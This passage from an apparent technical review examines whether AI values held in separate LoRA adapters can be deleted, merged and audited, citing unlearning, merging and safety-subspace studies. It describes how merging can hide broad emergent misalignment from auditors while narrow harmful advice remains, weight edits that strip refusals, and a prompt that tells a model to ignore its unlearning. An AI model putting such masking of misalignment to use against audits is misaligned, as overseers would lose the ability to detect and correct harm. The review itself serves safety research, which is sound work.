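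Comparing next-token probabilities avoids the sampling noise. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, did this with two Qwen2.5 models and found that fully unloading the adapter's added parameters restored the original probabilities to within numerical precision. Models whose shared weights had been changed directly did not recover at all, but the test did not allow restoring them from a saved copy of the original weights, which would have worked just as exactly. An adapter is better than a backup only when the developer wants to undo one change and keep others.

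Exact deletion removes everything in the adapter, including anything the developer wanted to keep. *MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) tested subtracting a whole adapter to remove some of the facts Llama 3.2 3B had learned. The model forgot 99.8% of the facts it was meant to forget but kept only 0.4% of those it was meant to keep, apparently because the one adapter held both. With the paper's own method, which edits selected parts of the adapter, the model forgot 77.4% and kept 71.6%. That is a much better balance, but the removal is no longer exact. A developer who might want to remove two behaviors separately has to separate them before training.

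### Role-specific experts

Few unlearning studies try to remove anything like a character. In *From Facts to Personas*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to play 15 fictional roles, using 100 examples for each. They then tried to remove two roles while keeping the other 13: Alvy Singer, a neurotic comedian, and Mater, a rusty tow truck with a strong Southern way of speaking. A role combines knowledge with tone, attitude and habits, so it resembles a set of dispositions more than a list of facts does.

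Each layer of Zeng and colleagues' model has three small adapters, called experts, and a router that mixes them. With an ordinary router, every role used much the same mixture, and the model performed about as well with any single expert as with all three. They therefore gave the router the role's identity as an extra input, and added one penalty for roles that use similar mixtures and another for experts whose weight changes point in similar directions. After training, they removed the two roles with gradient-based unlearning. They couldn't just delete an expert, because 15 roles share the three experts. In one example, the experts seemed to have specialized in knowledge, emotion and reasoning, not in particular characters.

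The study uses six scores for each group of roles. ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording an answer shares with a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini rates the other five from 0 to 10: identity, emotion, knowledge, meaning and personality. After rescaling all scores to run from 0 to 1, the researchers combine them into an overall deviation score,

ODS = 100 · √( (1/6) · Σ [ (1 − r_d)² + f_d² ] ),

where r_d is the score on measure d for the retained roles and f_d is the score for the roles to be forgotten. Lower is better, and zero would mean perfect acting in 13 roles and complete failure in two.

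| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a task vector | 80.1 | 80.6 |
| Preference-based unlearning, ordinary experts | 44.8 | 61.1 |
| Preference-based unlearning, role-specific experts | 37.1 | 40.9 |

For the task vector, Zeng and colleagues trained one adapter on all 15 roles and another on the two unwanted roles, then subtracted the second from the first. This was hardly better than doing nothing, for which the formula gives about 81 for Llama and 82 for Qwen, based on the role-specific models' scores before any removal. They attribute this to all roles sharing the same low-rank weights, so that subtracting some roles disturbs the others.

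The separate scores support this. On Llama, subtraction lowered the identity score of the unwanted roles to 7.20, close to the 7.41 they had before any role training. But it also lowered the score of the retained roles to 6.83, below their original 7.22. The second adapter had probably learned a lot about role-playing in general, and subtracting it removed that general ability from every character. The researchers also tried only one subtraction strength.

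However, ODS is a poor measure of rollback. A method that returned the unwanted roles exactly to their scores before role training, and left the other roles untouched, would have an ODS of about 76 on Llama and 80 on Qwen by the same formula, which looks like failure. The methods with low scores push the unwanted roles far below their original level. After one of these methods was applied, the model was asked a question about New York as Alvy Singer and answered, "It's just nothing, it's nothing". That may suit a developer who wants the character gone permanently, but it doesn't restore the earlier model.

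The study also tested whether a prompt telling the model to ignore its unlearning could bring the roles back. After gradient ascent on Qwen, the prompt raised the identity score from 0.00 to 4.89 with ordinary experts, but only from 0.04 to 0.62 with role-specific ones. After another unlearning method, the score with role-specific experts rose more, from 0.69 to 2.42. The resistance to prompts is encouraging, but further training is a harder test of whether the roles stay removed.

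### Deleting a component from the middle of a sequence

Suppose a developer trains component 1 on the base model and then trains component 2 with component 1 attached. Deleting component 1 leaves θ₀ + Δ₂, which nobody has trained or tested. The overseer would prefer θ₀ + Δ₂′, where Δ₂′ is the update the second stage would have learned without component 1.

A model with a single weight shows how far apart these can be. Suppose the second stage pulls the weight toward a target w* and closes a fraction q of the distance it starts with. Then

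Δ₂ = q(w* − θ₀ − Δ₁) and Δ₂′ = q(w* − θ₀),

which gives

θ₀ + Δ₂ = (θ₀ + Δ₂′) − qΔ₁.

Deletion therefore leaves an error of qΔ₁. If the second stage barely trains this weight, q is near 0 and deletion is almost exact. If the second stage reaches its target, q is 1 and the error is as large as component 1.

Suppose a model's answers score 50 for warmth, component 1 raises the score to 70, and the second stage trains the model toward 60, so component 2 learns to subtract 10. Deleting component 1 leaves a score of 40, although the second stage alone would have produced 60. In a real network, q would vary across directions in the weights, so deletion could be nearly exact for one behavior and badly wrong for another.

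Deleting a component exactly restores the model that existed just before that component's training if the developer trained it last, froze everything beneath it, and kept its weights in a separate file. Deletion also gives the right weights if the developer trained every component on the base model alone and the data for component 2 didn't come from a model with component 1 attached. In that case Δ₂ equals Δ₂′, though the remaining combination still needs testing.

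In all other cases, deletion is an approximation, and an exact result requires repeating the later training. With SISA, the developer trains on each shard's data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each one. To remove a slice, the developer returns to the checkpoint before it and trains again on everything that came after. The earlier the slice, the more training the developer must repeat. Post-training took about nine days for Olmo 3, so repeating it may be practical for a serious problem.

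Inoculation adapters are one experimental test of deleting an earlier component, and deleting them also weakened the wanted trait. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied the order of stages more directly, but removed a stage by unlearning instead of deletion. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, with the other three in a fixed order. The researchers then used the same procedure in every model to unlearn the refusals, which are a disposition.

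The results depended heavily on the order of the training stages. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the refusal stage came first, but only by 2.9 when it came last. The effect on mathematics accuracy also differed between orders, by more than 20 percentage points in the two largest models. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, refusals were hardest to unlearn when the model had just learned them. With stored adapters, by contrast, the latest one is the easiest to remove exactly.

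Yu and colleagues also prove for linear models that no method of this kind can work for every order. With one weight and one example x, each step of gradient ascent on the squared error multiplies the gap between two models by

1 + 2ηx²,

where η is the step size. If 2ηx² is 0.1, a small gap left by different training orders grows almost sevenfold in 20 steps. The two models can't both end up matching the same retrained model. Subtracting one fixed weight difference from both would leave the gap as it was. The proof covers only methods that use nothing but the data to be forgotten, so it doesn't apply to systems that a developer builds for deletion from the start.

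Training order also affected whether the unlearning was superficial. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two differently worded unsafe answers to each of 40 requests, then unlearned one wording. Only that wording became unlikely in four of the six training orders, while both became unlikely in the other two. An auditor who tested only the unlearned wording would have gotten the same result for all six models.

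### What durability means for a value

The strict relearning test doesn't carry over to values. Learning the date of one event barely helps a model predict the date of another, but a model that learns to flatter people about their poems may well start flattering them about their business plans. A model that never had the disposition would also generalize this way to some extent, so the return of flattery on new questions is not evidence that the removal failed. For a value, the test has to compare how quickly the model relearns it with how quickly a model that never had the component learns it. Even if both are equally slow, how long the removal lasts still depends on the training data.

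Removing a behavior may still not be very durable, because ordinary training data can contain examples of it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to reduce refusals of harmful requests, and the average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on a general instruction dataset in which roughly 0.1% of the examples were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, and the edit lost 69% of its effect on average. After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, the rate was only 7% and the edit lost 2% of its effect. Because the datasets differed, these results don't show that one training method is safer than the other.

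The fine-tuning brought refusals back without undoing the edit. On average, it restored only 0.4% of what the edit had taken out of the weights, and the new changes were mostly unrelated to the original pattern. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models may have used other refusal circuits they already had. An auditor who inspected the weights would have found the edit almost intact and could have concluded that the behavior was still gone. A second edit, which changed style by making answers shorter, survived the same fine-tuning fully in three models but lost most or all of its effect in the other two.

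The models in this study had learned to refuse during their original training, so the edit suppressed a disposition that was still available to them. Detaching a value component would leave fewer traces if the component were the only source of the value, but that is unlikely for most values because the base model has dispositions of its own. An overseer can therefore expect deletion to remove what the component added, but not to hold the behavior at its new level through later training. For instance, someone who detached an overcautious refusal component might see the excess refusals return after fine-tuning on a dataset with only a few examples of them. Glass and colleagues recommend retesting the edited behavior after any further training, and this makes sense for deleted components too.

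## What happens when adapters are combined

Under the proposal, a developer would deploy many components at once, and an overseer who removed one would expect the others to keep working. Experiments on combined adapters partly support this expectation. One model can improve on several separately trained values at once, and some of the damage blamed on merging came from a faulty adapter. But several techniques that improve the combined model also make it harder to tell which adapter produces which behavior.

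### Sums, averages, TIES and DARE

A plain sum adds every adapter's weight difference at full strength, while task arithmetic often multiplies them all by the same factor, such as 0.5. A weighted average uses coefficients that sum to one, so a uniform average of four adapters applies each at a quarter of its strength.

Adapters often push the same weight in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancel. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) uses two common methods to reduce this conflict. TIES sets the smaller changes in each set of weight changes to zero. At each weight, it then checks whether the remaining changes add up to a positive or a negative number, discards those with the opposite sign and averages the rest. DARE sets a random share p of the changes in each set to zero and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, half of the changes disappear and the rest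 double, so the expected total stays the same but fewer changes conflict.

The choice of method affects rollback. Suppose three adapters change one weight by +0.6, +0.2 and −0.5, all large enough for TIES to keep:

| Method | All three adapters | After removing the first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Uniform average | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| TIES | +0.40 | −0.50 |

With the plain sum, removing the first adapter subtracts exactly the 0.6 it added. With TIES, the weight moves by 0.9 because the majority sign flips, which drops the second adapter's change and brings in the third's. An overseer who removes one adapter from a TIES merge therefore also changes what the others contribute. Averaging has a milder version of this problem because, as in TrinityX, the remaining adapters' shares grow unless the developer keeps the old averaging weights. With DARE, the developer can remove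 an adapter exactly if they recorded which entries were dropped.

### One adapter per value

In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested something close to the proposal. They trained four LoRA adapters on a frozen base model, one each for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. Instruction-following is partly a skill, and the other three are dispositions. The training data were pairs of answers, with each answer scored from 1 to 5 on all four values. They assigned each pair to the value on which its answers' scores differed most, then balanced the sets so that every adapter had 5,457 pairs.

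Their merging rule extends TIES. It keeps the largest 20% of each adapter's changes, chooses one sign for each weight, and gives an adapter more influence where its change favors better answers for its own value. They then train the merged adapter for one more pass through the data for all four values, using DPO with a penalty for departing from the averaged predictions of the original adapters.

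The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The overall score averages five benchmarks. The other columns show how often a judge preferred the model's answers to open-ended requests, and how often the model gave a higher probability to the more honest of two answers.

| Version | Overall | Open-ended requests | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.18 | 29.80 | 49.18 |
| One adapter, ordinary DPO on all pairs | 42.28 | 31.14 | 54.10 |
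| Uniform average of the four adapters | 46.36 | 31.20 | 67.21 |
| MAPES merge, no further training | 35.70 | 0.30 | 52.46 |
| MAPES merge, then joint DPO only | 46.39 | 24.90 | 68.85 |
| Full MAPES | 49.02 | 34.20 | 72.13 |

Before joint training, the merged adapter scored well below the base model, mostly because it could hardly answer open-ended requests. Its honesty score was still slightly above the base model's, so the merge seems to have damaged the model's writing more than its values.

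The merging rule is a more likely cause than the one Kim and Lee give, which is that adapters with separate training histories don't combine well. A uniform average of the same four adapters scored 46.36 with no further training. If only one adapter's change to a weight remains after trimming, the merging rule applies that change at full strength, while the average applies a quarter of it, so the rule may have made the merged change too large.

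The results for the uniform average are encouraging for the proposal. On all four models in the study, it beat ordinary DPO training of a single adapter on the same pairs by 0.9 to 4.1 points. However, on three of the four models, it scored below the base model on a strict test of following instructions.

### How joint training blurs the record

Joint training raised the merged adapter's score by more than 13 points, but it gave up the clean record of which weights hold which value. The final weights are

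θ = θ0 + merge(Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃, Δ₄) + Δ_joint,

and the method outputs everything after θ0 as a single adapter. Δ_joint comes from the data for all four values, so no part of it belongs to one of them. Suppose an overseer repeated the merge without the honesty adapter and added Δ_joint back. The model would keep whatever honesty it had learned during joint training. It would also keep corrections fitted to a model with the honesty adapter, which is the usual problem with deleting a component that later training built on. A training log could trace a bad behavior to the joint stage, but not to one value.

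To remove the honesty training more cleanly, the developer could merge the other three original adapters and repeat the joint training without the honesty data. This would take less compute than starting over, since on Qwen2.5-7B training the four adapters took 28.0 GPU-hours and the joint training took 10.9. The developer could also stop at the uniform average, from which an overseer can subtract exactly a quarter of any adapter. Across the four models, the average scored 1.7 to 4.2 points lower than the full method, though it had also received a quarter less training.

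Even with a clean record of the weights, an adapter may not have the effect it is named for. Kim and Lee tried averages in which one adapter had a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2. Favoring the honesty or helpfulness adapter did not raise the trait it was named for. Favoring the truthfulness adapter raised truthfulness, but favoring the honesty adapter raised it almost as much.

The uniform average also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on two tests of harmlessness from 36.97 to 50.06, although Kim and Lee had trained no adapter for harmlessness. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose by only about one point. An overseer trying to trace the gain would find no component labeled "harmlessness".

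### Adapters that merge better when they overlap

*VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found stronger conflicts between values in LLaMA2-7B, using reward models to score its answers (higher is better). Training only for harmlessness lowered the honesty score from −3.2 to −14.4. Averaging three adapters, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, improved the helpfulness and honesty scores but lowered the harmlessness score from −0.52 to −1.38.

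Their solution is to train only on pairs of answers about which the values agree. For each pair, they compute the gap g_i between the preferred and the rejected answer on every value i, using reward models with comparable scales. The consistency of the pair is

(g₁ + g₂ + ... + g_n) / (√n · ‖g‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the list of gaps. With two values, gaps of 1 and 1 give a consistency of 1, and gaps of 1 and −1 give 0. Xu and colleagues drop the pairs with low consistency, train one adapter per value on the rest and merge the adapters with a weighted average. With three values, this raised the average score from 0.19 to 2.39. The group's earlier method, which trains the adapters to be independent of one another, scored 0.75.

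A two-value experiment shows what the filtering does to the separate adapters:

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Helpfulness adapter, all pairs | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness adapter, all pairs | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Both merged, all pairs | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness adapter, filtered pairs | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmlessness adapter, filtered pairs | 1.25 | 0.71 |
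| Both merged, filtered pairs | 2.20 | 0.57 |

These rows can serve as a rough deletion test, if the remaining adapter returns to full strength. Without filtering, deleting the harmlessness adapter lowers harmlessness from −0.01 to −2.56, far below the base model. With filtering, deleting it lowers harmlessness only to 0.12 and hardly affects helpfulness. Deletion is therefore much safer with filtered adapters, but it removes less than half of the harmlessness the model had gained, because the helpfulness adapter also increases harmlessness. The filtered adapters are also more alike in their weights. They combine well partly because each one adds some of the behavior the other was trained for, which makes it harder to attribute a value to one adapter.

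### Five personality traits at once

Sun and colleagues studied personality traits, which are dispositions but not values in the usual sense. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 dialogues each, training one copy toward a high level and one toward a low level of each Big Five trait, such as extraversion or agreeableness. They then subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights to get ten "personality vectors". They interviewed each model with a standard 44-item personality questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

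When a single vector was added at strengths from 0.1 to 2.0, the trait's score closely followed the strength, with a correlation above 0.9. Adding five vectors at once, one per trait, lowered the average correlation to 0.58. DARE raised it to 0.65, while TIES alone made almost no difference. Describing the five traits in the prompt instead gave 0.83.

The drop from 0.9 to 0.58 probably overstates the loss of control, because the five-trait models used only strengths from 0.1 to 0.4. If the scores were equally noisy in both tests, this narrower range alone could lower a correlation from 0.95 to about 0.6.

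The range was narrow because models followed instructions less well once the five vectors' strengths added up to more than 2, and this is better evidence of a limit. A single vector could use a strength of 2 without this problem, but splitting that total among five vectors left 0.4 for each.

The vectors also contain more than their traits. Sun and colleagues report that subtracting a vector from the original model pushes the trait the opposite way, but their scores only partly support this. Subtracting the high-trait vectors lowered all five traits. Subtracting the low-trait vectors should have raised them, but it lowered all five too, including agreeableness, which fell from 4.24 to 3.60. Some of the resulting answers included disclaimers that an AI has no feelings. The vectors probably all contain a general tendency to talk like a person, which subtraction removes along with the trait.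 An overseer who removed one vector from a five-trait model would also remove some of that tendency.

### Broad misalignment can fade before the narrow harm

Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters that cause emergent misalignment. One had learned to give bad medical advice and another to give risky financial advice. Eight general questions measured the broad misalignment. Eight matching questions set in a medical or financial context measured the narrow harm that each adapter had learned directly. For a mixing weight λ, the merged change is

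(1 − λ)Δ_harmful + λΔ_other,

with the second adapter scaled to the size of the first in the tests with harmless partners. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained in Qwen2.5-14B. For two misaligned adapters, 100% means the weighted average of their separate rates.

| Second adapter | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also misaligned | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
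| Harmless | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |

Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B, and across both models 83% to 96% of the misalignment remained when both adapters were misaligned. An auditor who tested the medical adapter in an equal mix with a harmless one would find almost no broad misalignment, even though nearly all of it remains when the medical adapter is mixed equally with the financial one.

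When only one adapter is harmful, the broad misalignment fades faster than the narrow harm. At a mixing weight of λ = 0.4, the Qwen model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across four harmful adapters and seven mixing weights, the share of narrow harm that remained was significantly larger than the share of broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly smaller in none.

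This is a serious problem for audits that check only broad behavior. Broad misalignment is a useful warning sign because general questions can reveal it even if the auditor doesn't know what the harmful training was about. Merging can remove most of this warning sign while leaving more than a third of the specific harm, so a model that passes the general questions may still give dangerous medical advice. Storing the adapters separately allows a better audit, in which the auditor tests each one at full strength on the base model, where broad misalignment is easiest to detect, and then questions the merged model about the subjects in each adapter's training record.

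Broad misalignment, the warning sign of narrow harm, fades sooner with TIES than with plain mixing. At λ = 0.1 on Qwen, plain mixing kept 85% of both behaviors, while TIES kept 48% of the broad misalignment and 66% of the narrow harm. Weakening an adapter without merging has a similar effect. When Zhou and Rodolà deleted a random 40% of an adapter's entries, roughly 20% to 30% of the narrow harm remained but no more than about 10% of the broad misalignment. An overseer who weakens a suspicious adapter instead of detaching it could therefore see little broad misalignment and miss the narrow harm that remains.

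The gap depends partly on the adapters having similar sizes. One strongly aligned partner adapter, left at its natural size, removed both kinds of misbehavior when it made up only 10% of the mix.

### Abilities that merging can't assemble

Zhou and Rodolà could not recover the auditing skill by merging activation oracles, which are adapters that answer questions about another model's internal states. One adapter was trained on classification and another on questions about system prompts. The test was to find a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of the oracles had trained on. An adapter trained jointly on both datasets found the word in 23.7% of cases, while the separate adapters found it in at most 9.5% and the merged ones in at most 12.6%.

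The best weighted sum of the two separate adapters accounts for only 37% of the joint adapter's weight change, measured by squared size. The remainder scored 0% on its own, but adding it back to the weighted sum gradually restored the skill. An overseer who tested only the remainder would wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

Knowledge stored in separate adapters can also fail to combine. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where the spouses live, then asked where a given person's spouse lives. Across six models with 3 to 70 billion weights, models with both adapters answered at most 8.8% of these questions correctly, even when prompted to reason step by step. A mathematical analysis of a one-layer model suggests that each adapter changes the response to one form of question, and that on a two-step question their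 sum blends two answers instead of using the first to find the second.

Accuracy rose to between 73.5% and 95.1% when both adapters were also trained on single facts and on worked two-step examples about invented people. When only one adapter had this extra training, accuracy stayed between 8.8% and 35.3%. In *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2026) extend the tests to code and to history and geography questions, and conclude that adapters combine well when their training data share a template for solving the task.

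The shared examples make rollback harder, much as the overlap in VC-Soup does. Both adapters now contain the two-step method, so detaching one doesn't remove it. These results concern skills and knowledge, but some values may need to be combined in a similar way. For example, a model might have to explain honestly why it refused a request when honesty and refusal are in different adapters.

### Reasoning that returns after suppression

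Merging can also weaken an adapter that holds some other behavior back. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, trained two adapters for Qwen3-14B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. One continued pretraining on medical text and the other taught the model to follow instructions. Zou merged them as

θ0 + αΔ_pretraining + (1 − α)Δ_instruction.

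As α rose, the model began to write out reasoning steps or their enclosing tags, even when the prompt forbade it. This behavior is a formatting habit rather than a value.

In Zou's interpretation, the pretraining adapter reactivates a behavior that the instruction adapter had suppressed. But raising α also weakens the instruction adapter, so the reasoning could return even if the pretraining adapter did nothing. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by keeping the instruction adapter at full strength while adding the pretraining adapter. The paper's main result, a 3- to 15-fold increase, can't distinguish them because it compares the two adapters used separately, not mixed.

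The wording of the prompt may also matter. The smaller Qwen3 8B, without any adapter, showed signs of written reasoning in 64% to 72% of answers when the prompt forbade the tags by name, but in only 1% to 2% when a milder prompt asked it not to show its reasoning.

Whichever explanation is right, a developer should be careful about averaging a safety adapter with others. If an adapter that suppresses a dangerous behavior is averaged uniformly with three others, it is applied at a quarter of its trained strength, and each additional adapter weakens it further. Summing the adapters keeps it at full strength, though the others may still counteract it.

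### Damage from a faulty adapter

Some apparent interference occurs simply because an adapter was made for a different base model or changes the weights too little to have an effect. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) checked public adapters for both problems. Two of the six they considered for Llama 3.1 8B failed. One changed almost nothing, and the other was made for Llama 3, an earlier model with the same architecture.

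Their tests concern skills. When a set of four adapters included both faulty ones, the plain sum lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 21.7 percentage points. Replacing the faulty adapters with sound ones reduced the drop to 9.2 points. Nearly all of the difference came from the adapter for the wrong base model. Comparing outputs on a few short prompts did not reveal the problem with that adapter, but checking its configuration file did.

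In a random sample of 80 public adapters for two base models, only six passed both checks, although many of the others would work on the models they were made for. A company that trains its own adapters can avoid mismatches by recording the base model for each one. But the result also suggests that adapters may stop working properly after even a modest update to the base model, so the company would have to retest them and perhaps retrain them.

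The main comparison used four sound adapters, for mathematics, code, general language and medicine:

| Method | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Plain sum | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Task arithmetic at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% |

At half strength, the adapters did not measurably reduce performance in mathematics. Coding accuracy was 6.7 points lower, but the test has only 164 problems, so the drop could be due to chance. DARE did about as badly as the plain sum, perhaps because its rescaling keeps the expected weight change at full strength.

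The study also allows a rough check of whether the adapters' effects add up. On their own, the mathematics, general language, medical and code adapters changed GSM8K accuracy by about −4.7, −5.3, +1.6 and −2.2 points. These changes total −10.6, and the plain sum of the adapters lowered accuracy by 10.5 points, so there is little sign of interaction. On a Mistral model, two adapters had separate effects of +2.9 and −13.3 points, but together they lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, not the 10.4 their sum would predict. The margin of error is several points in both cases. Summed LoRA adapters also got worse when Roland and colleagues switched on four topics at once, while GRAM's modules did not.

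At half strength, the mathematics score fell by only 0.2 points, rather than the roughly 5 points expected if damage were proportional to strength. Lowering the strength is therefore an easy way to reduce interference, but it also weakens the adapters' intended effects. These four adapters had small intended effects to begin with, since only the mathematics adapter clearly improved its own target skill, by one point. A value component might lose much more. Zhou and Rodolà's medical adapter kept only about 1% of its broad misalignment in an equal mix with a harmless adapter, and an equally broad but desirable disposition could fade in the same way.

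## Why separate weights do not guarantee separate behaviors

Adapters can interfere with each other even when they change different weights. Two adapters can seem harmless when tested separately and still produce a new behavior together. An overseer therefore can't establish that behaviors are separable by comparing weights alone. Training can make behaviors more or less separable, but the methods researchers have tried so far leave some interference.

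### Two inert changes that act together

Consider one unit of a network, which outputs

max(0, w · x − 1),

where x is the input and w is the unit's list of weights. The output stays at zero until w · x exceeds 1. Let x = (1, 1) and let w start at (0, 0). One component adds (0.8, 0) to the weights and another adds (0, 0.8). The two changes are orthogonal, meaning that they are at right angles and their dot product is zero.

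| Components attached | w · x | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.8 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The interaction is 0.6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.6, which is the entire output. A tester who examined either component alone on this input would conclude that it does nothing.

The threshold causes the interaction. Without it, the unit would output w · x − 1, the four results would be −1, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.6, and the interaction would be 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = 0. Language models contain many units with thresholds or similar nonlinearities.

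The interaction also depends on the input and on the strength of the changes. With x = (1, 0), the second component contributes nothing and the output is zero in every case. This is why components for unrelated topics can be disentangled, while two values are harder to separate because both matter for most inputs. At half strength, the two components raise w · x to only 0.8, so the interaction disappears. This is one way that weakening adapters can reduce interference when a developer merges them.

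Components can interact even when they are in different layers. Suppose two layers each multiply their input by a weight of 1, and each component raises one of these weights to 1.5. An input of 1 becomes 1.5 with either component alone and 2.25 with both, so the interaction is 2.25 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.25. This happens even though neither layer has a threshold, because the output depends on the product of the two weights, which is not linear in the two weights together.

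### Forcing adapters to be orthogonal

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested orthogonality in the image generator SDXL. They trained 30 adapters, each for one concept such as a particular object, and combined them in pairs to generate images containing both concepts. In the orthogonal version, a random mask assigned each number in a layer's output to only one of the two adapters, so their contributions to that layer were exactly orthogonal.

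The orthogonal version discards half of each adapter's output, which could affect the images by itself. As a control, Zhang and colleagues dropped a random half of each adapter's output independently, so the remaining contributions could overlap. They compared the two versions and a plain sum on 1,740 sets of images, and five people judged which image in a pair better represented both concepts. The orthogonal version won 52.7% of comparisons with the control, which is close to a tie. The plain sum won 81.3% of comparisons with the orthogonal version, probably because dropping outputs made the images worse.

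Orthogonality therefore barely helped keep the two concepts distinct. A likely reason is that it holds only at the layer where the mask applies. The next layer receives both contributions and can combine them, as the unit with the threshold does.

The experiment used pictures of objects, not language or values, and the researchers made the adapters orthogonal only after training them. Training adapters to be independent may work better, as it did for Xu and colleagues' value vectors.

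### Orthogonality can fade during training

Developers also can't rely on orthogonality to protect an existing value during later training, because fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's safety training. A random change to the weights would be expected to have little effect. In a model with n weights, a random direction has on average d/n of its squared length in any given set of d directions. If honesty depended on 1,000 directions out of 8 billion, a random change would have about 0.00001% of its squared length there, so fine-tuning on mathematics would hardly affect honesty if it changed the weights in a random direction.

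Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain this by the curvature of the training loss. A simplified version of their argument needs only two directions. Let a be the distance the model has moved along the direction that helps with the new task, and b the distance along a direction that a value depends on. Suppose the loss near the starting point is

L = −a − γab,

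where γ is the strength of the coupling between the two directions. At the start, a and b are both zero, so the gradient pushes only along a. But once a has grown, the gradient also pushes along b with a strength of γa. If a grows in proportion to the training time t, then approximately

b = γt²/2.

If damage to the value grows as λb²/2, where λ measures how sensitive the value is to this direction, the damage is about λγ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training under three conditions: the value depends on a small set of very sensitive directions, the first updates avoid them, and the coupling is not zero. They also make the idealized assumption that the original model already matches the desired answers exactly, though they say weaker assumptions are enough.

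The proof shows why checking the first update isn't enough. This kind of drift requires the coupling, so the proof doesn't show that all fine-tuning damages values. Storing the value in a frozen adapter wouldn't prevent the drift, because a new adapter can counteract the frozen one without changing its file.

In the two-direction example, a developer could stop the drift by removing the part along b from every update. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same idea to protect general abilities from safety training. The method estimates which directions matter for those abilities, removes them from each safety update, and regularly updates the estimate. Springer and colleagues doubt that corrections based only on gradients are enough, because the sensitive directions can themselves change as the model moves. In either case, the protection depends on how accurately the developer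 can estimate which directions to protect.

### The search for a safety subspace

These defenses assume that a value has directions of its own. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for safety on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They computed the weight difference between each base model and its aligned version, then used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of that difference. The space these directions span is a candidate "safety subspace". They also built candidates from models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers.

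Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, which teach a skill, and on harmful answers, which weaken a disposition. Neither kind of update was especially concentrated in the candidate subspaces. But when they kept only the part of an update inside a subspace, it had more effect than an equally large part in random directions, for both kinds of training. Any change along the main directions of alignment training seems to have a large effect on behavior.

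The test closest to a rollback used a training set of 20% harmful examples and 80% mathematics. When the update was filtered, harmfulness and mathematics accuracy rose and fell together. If safety had its own subspace, filtering should have removed the harmfulness and kept the accuracy. Removing the main alignment directions reduced mathematics accuracy faster than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

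The table shows how weak the connection is in three of the models. It gives the share of each change that remained when the researchers kept only the part of the update along the strongest half of the alignment directions. For the harmfulness scores, GPT-4o-mini rated answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5.

| Model | Gain in mathematics kept | Increase in harmfulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 62% | 41% |
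| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 45% |

The filter favored mathematics in the smallest model and harm in the largest, so an overseer couldn't rely on it to be selective. The figure for mathematics in the largest model is especially rough, because fine-tuning raised that model's accuracy by only seven points.

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace without assuming where it was. Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite directions, so both should change such a subspace if it exists. But the updates for mathematics and harmful answers overlapped most. In the models tuned only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one. The weight-space results were similar when the safety tuning used DPO, and no single layer separated safety from general learning.

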